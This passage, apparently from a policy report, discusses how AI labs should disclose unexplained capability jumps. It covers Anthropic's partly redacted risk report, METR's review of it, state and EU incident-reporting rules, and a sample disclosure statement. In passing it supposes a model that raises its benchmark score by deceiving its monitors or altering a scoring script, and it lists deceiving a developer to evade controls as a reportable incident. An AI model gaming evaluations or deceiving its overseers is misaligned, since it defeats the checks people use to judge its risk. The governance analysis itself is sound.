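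Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

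The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a doubling of the pace of progress. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for a quantity like this. The chance that the true value exceeds two is then about 44%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that figure, but "not yet" suggests a chance close to zero.

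METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment 113 days after the date the risk report covered.

That same August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Both companies had uncertain evidence about a threshold, but only OpenAI told the public about the uncertainty. Anthropic's wording later improved. Mowshowitz notes that its document on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's review, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Giving a minimum makes it clear that the true figure may be higher.

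METR had also criticised the evidence in an earlier report as inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

### Anthropic's redactions and its reasons

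Alongside its review, METR published its broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say where it had relied on this material.

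Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, made a similar argument on X. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

This reason is serious because publishing evidence that would help rivals build more powerful models sooner could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. A few weeks later OpenAI published its own pretraining loss, so at least one company judged that it could safely release an important internal measure.

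Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to aim for as few redactions as possible, to disclose that each one exists, and to try to explain it briefly. The policy also describes a full external review, in which reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewers publish their view of the redactions, including whether the company has reasonably balanced its interests against the public's.

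That full review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. So when Anthropic judges that the speed-up is "not yet" a factor of two, it is also partly deciding whether it must submit to the strictest outside check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic should let someone else decide whether a model crosses the threshold, or require the review whenever it can't rule that out.

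In other ways, Anthropic disclosed more than it had to. It described Model 2, an unreleased model it was using internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against human intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on changed thresholds and redactions, and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

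Anthropic's description of Model 2 is a good example of careful wording. On a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead. Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and said it was a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so readers could compare it with models they already knew.

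METR's access to Anthropic also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. It took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

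The terms differ from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have blocked publication of their October review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers need to know about a veto even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid it.

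### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

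- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

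An unexplained score jump fits none of these. The first three require actual harm. The fourth could apply if the investigation found that the model had raised its score by deceiving the people monitoring it, because an ordinary coding benchmark is not designed to provoke deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and altering one scoring script probably wouldn't.

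SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A jump that changed such an assessment should appear in these summaries, possibly months after the lab noticed it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

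New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its final version closely follows California's definitions, so a jump alone is unlikely to qualify as an incident there either. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could ask how the company handled surprising results.

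The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Type of harm | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
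| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A surprising score is not a serious incident under these rules. However, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities can be such a reason. This is the closest the rules come to requiring a company to tell a regulator about an unexplained jump. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a model a company uses only internally.

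None of these rules sets a deadline for reporting the jump itself, so a lab could comply with all of them and still wait weeks before telling anyone outside that it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

### Who should hear what

The norms in the rest of this section are recommendations that go beyond current law. The second row of the table can apply on the first day, before the lab has finished any checks.

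| What the lab knows | Regulator and outside evaluator | Existing users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score has jumped, and nobody has rerun the test | Nothing yet | Nothing, unless their access changes | Nothing |
| The lab can't rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold | The full result, within 24 hours | Any new restrictions and the reason | A warning within 3 days: "We cannot rule out that…" |
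| The gain survives the lab's own checks, including fresh questions | All the data, and access to the model for the evaluator | Any changes to safeguards | A preliminary result: "We measured a gain that we cannot yet explain" |
| An outside evaluator finds the gain with its own test | The evaluator's full report | What the model can do, and where it fails | A claim about ability: "The model can…" |
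| The gain was false | The cause, and how the lab found it | A correction, if they heard the claim | A correction, if the lab said anything in public |

Three days should be enough time to issue a warning, since OpenAI published its statement about Astra within a day. If a small lab has no regulator that can receive such reports securely, it should at least tell an outside evaluator.

A lab should state a number's main limitation in the same sentence as the number, because news reports often drop whatever comes later. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed covered only well-specified tasks and was very uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary is fair for its length, but it omits both the restriction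 to well-specified tasks and the uncertainty.

A lab should also avoid publishing figures that readers could easily mistake for something more impressive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Announcing that "our staff are 12 times faster" would have misled readers about the company, even though it matched the poll.

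### Minimum details, corrections and hazardous information

Whenever a lab makes a public claim about a jump, it should publish at least the following:

- the old and new scores, their margins of error, and the change the lab had predicted
- how many benchmarks and checkpoints it compared before it noticed the jump
- the harness, tools, token limits and grader, and how it counted crashes and cheating
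- which checks it has finished, who did them, and which remain
- who is using the model now, and with what safeguards
- what it has withheld and why, and whether it could veto or edit the outside evaluator's report
- the date of the next update.

Leaving a score out can be the honest choice. Cursor, for example, omitted a contaminated CursorBench result from its announcement of Grok 4.5 and explained why.

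Corrections should reach the same audience as the original claim. If a senior executive announced the result in a post, they should post the correction from the same account within two working days of the lab confirming the error. The original should stay visible with a note attached. Deleting it, as Weil did, stops the error from spreading but also removes the evidence of what the company said. METR set a good example when it reviewed the February risk report. It published both its original review and one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and told readers to rely on the original.

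Some details are too dangerous to publish. A lab should not describe an unpatched software flaw or a working method for making a weapon, and in biology even the list of test questions may help an attacker. The lab can still publish the size of the gain, the confidence interval and the safeguards. It should also decide when it will reconsider each detail it withholds, such as after software developers have fixed the flaw.

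The lab can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short string computed from the file that would change if anyone altered even one character. When the lab later releases the report or shows it to a court, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the report since. A hash doesn't show that the report was accurate, so an outside reviewer still needs to read it.

Even when a lab has good reasons to redact its methods, it should never leave its doubts out of the public version. If staff write in the private version that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, the public version should include that judgment. This would reveal almost nothing to a rival, and it would have removed most of the difference between Anthropic's two versions.

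### A sample statement

Suppose a lab has found a jump on a hacking test, and the gain has survived all its own checks. An outside evaluator has not yet started work. The lab could publish the following statement, with invented figures:

> We have measured a gain on one test of hacking skill that we cannot yet explain, and we do not know whether the model is more capable in real attacks. On 200 new questions, an unreleased model scored 56% and its predecessor scored 43%, a gain of 13 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 20). We had predicted a gain of 0 to 8 points. We first noticed the jump while comparing 20 checkpoints on 30 benchmarks, then wrote the new questions to test it. The gain also appears with a second harness and a second grader. We found no leaked answers, but our search could have missed paraphrased ones. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. An independent evaluator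 will start next week, and we have no right to veto or edit its conclusions. Our policy requires stronger safeguards if a model can score 60% on this test. We cannot rule out that this model can, so only the investigating team may use it, on machines with no internet access. Customers have never had access to it. We are withholding the questions and the model's answers because they could help attackers, but the evaluator will see all of them. We will publish an update on this page within 30 days, whatever the evaluator finds.

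The first sentence would still be accurate if a newspaper quoted only that. If the evaluator later traced the gain to a fault, the lab would have to explain the fault but would not have to withdraw a claim about what the model can do.
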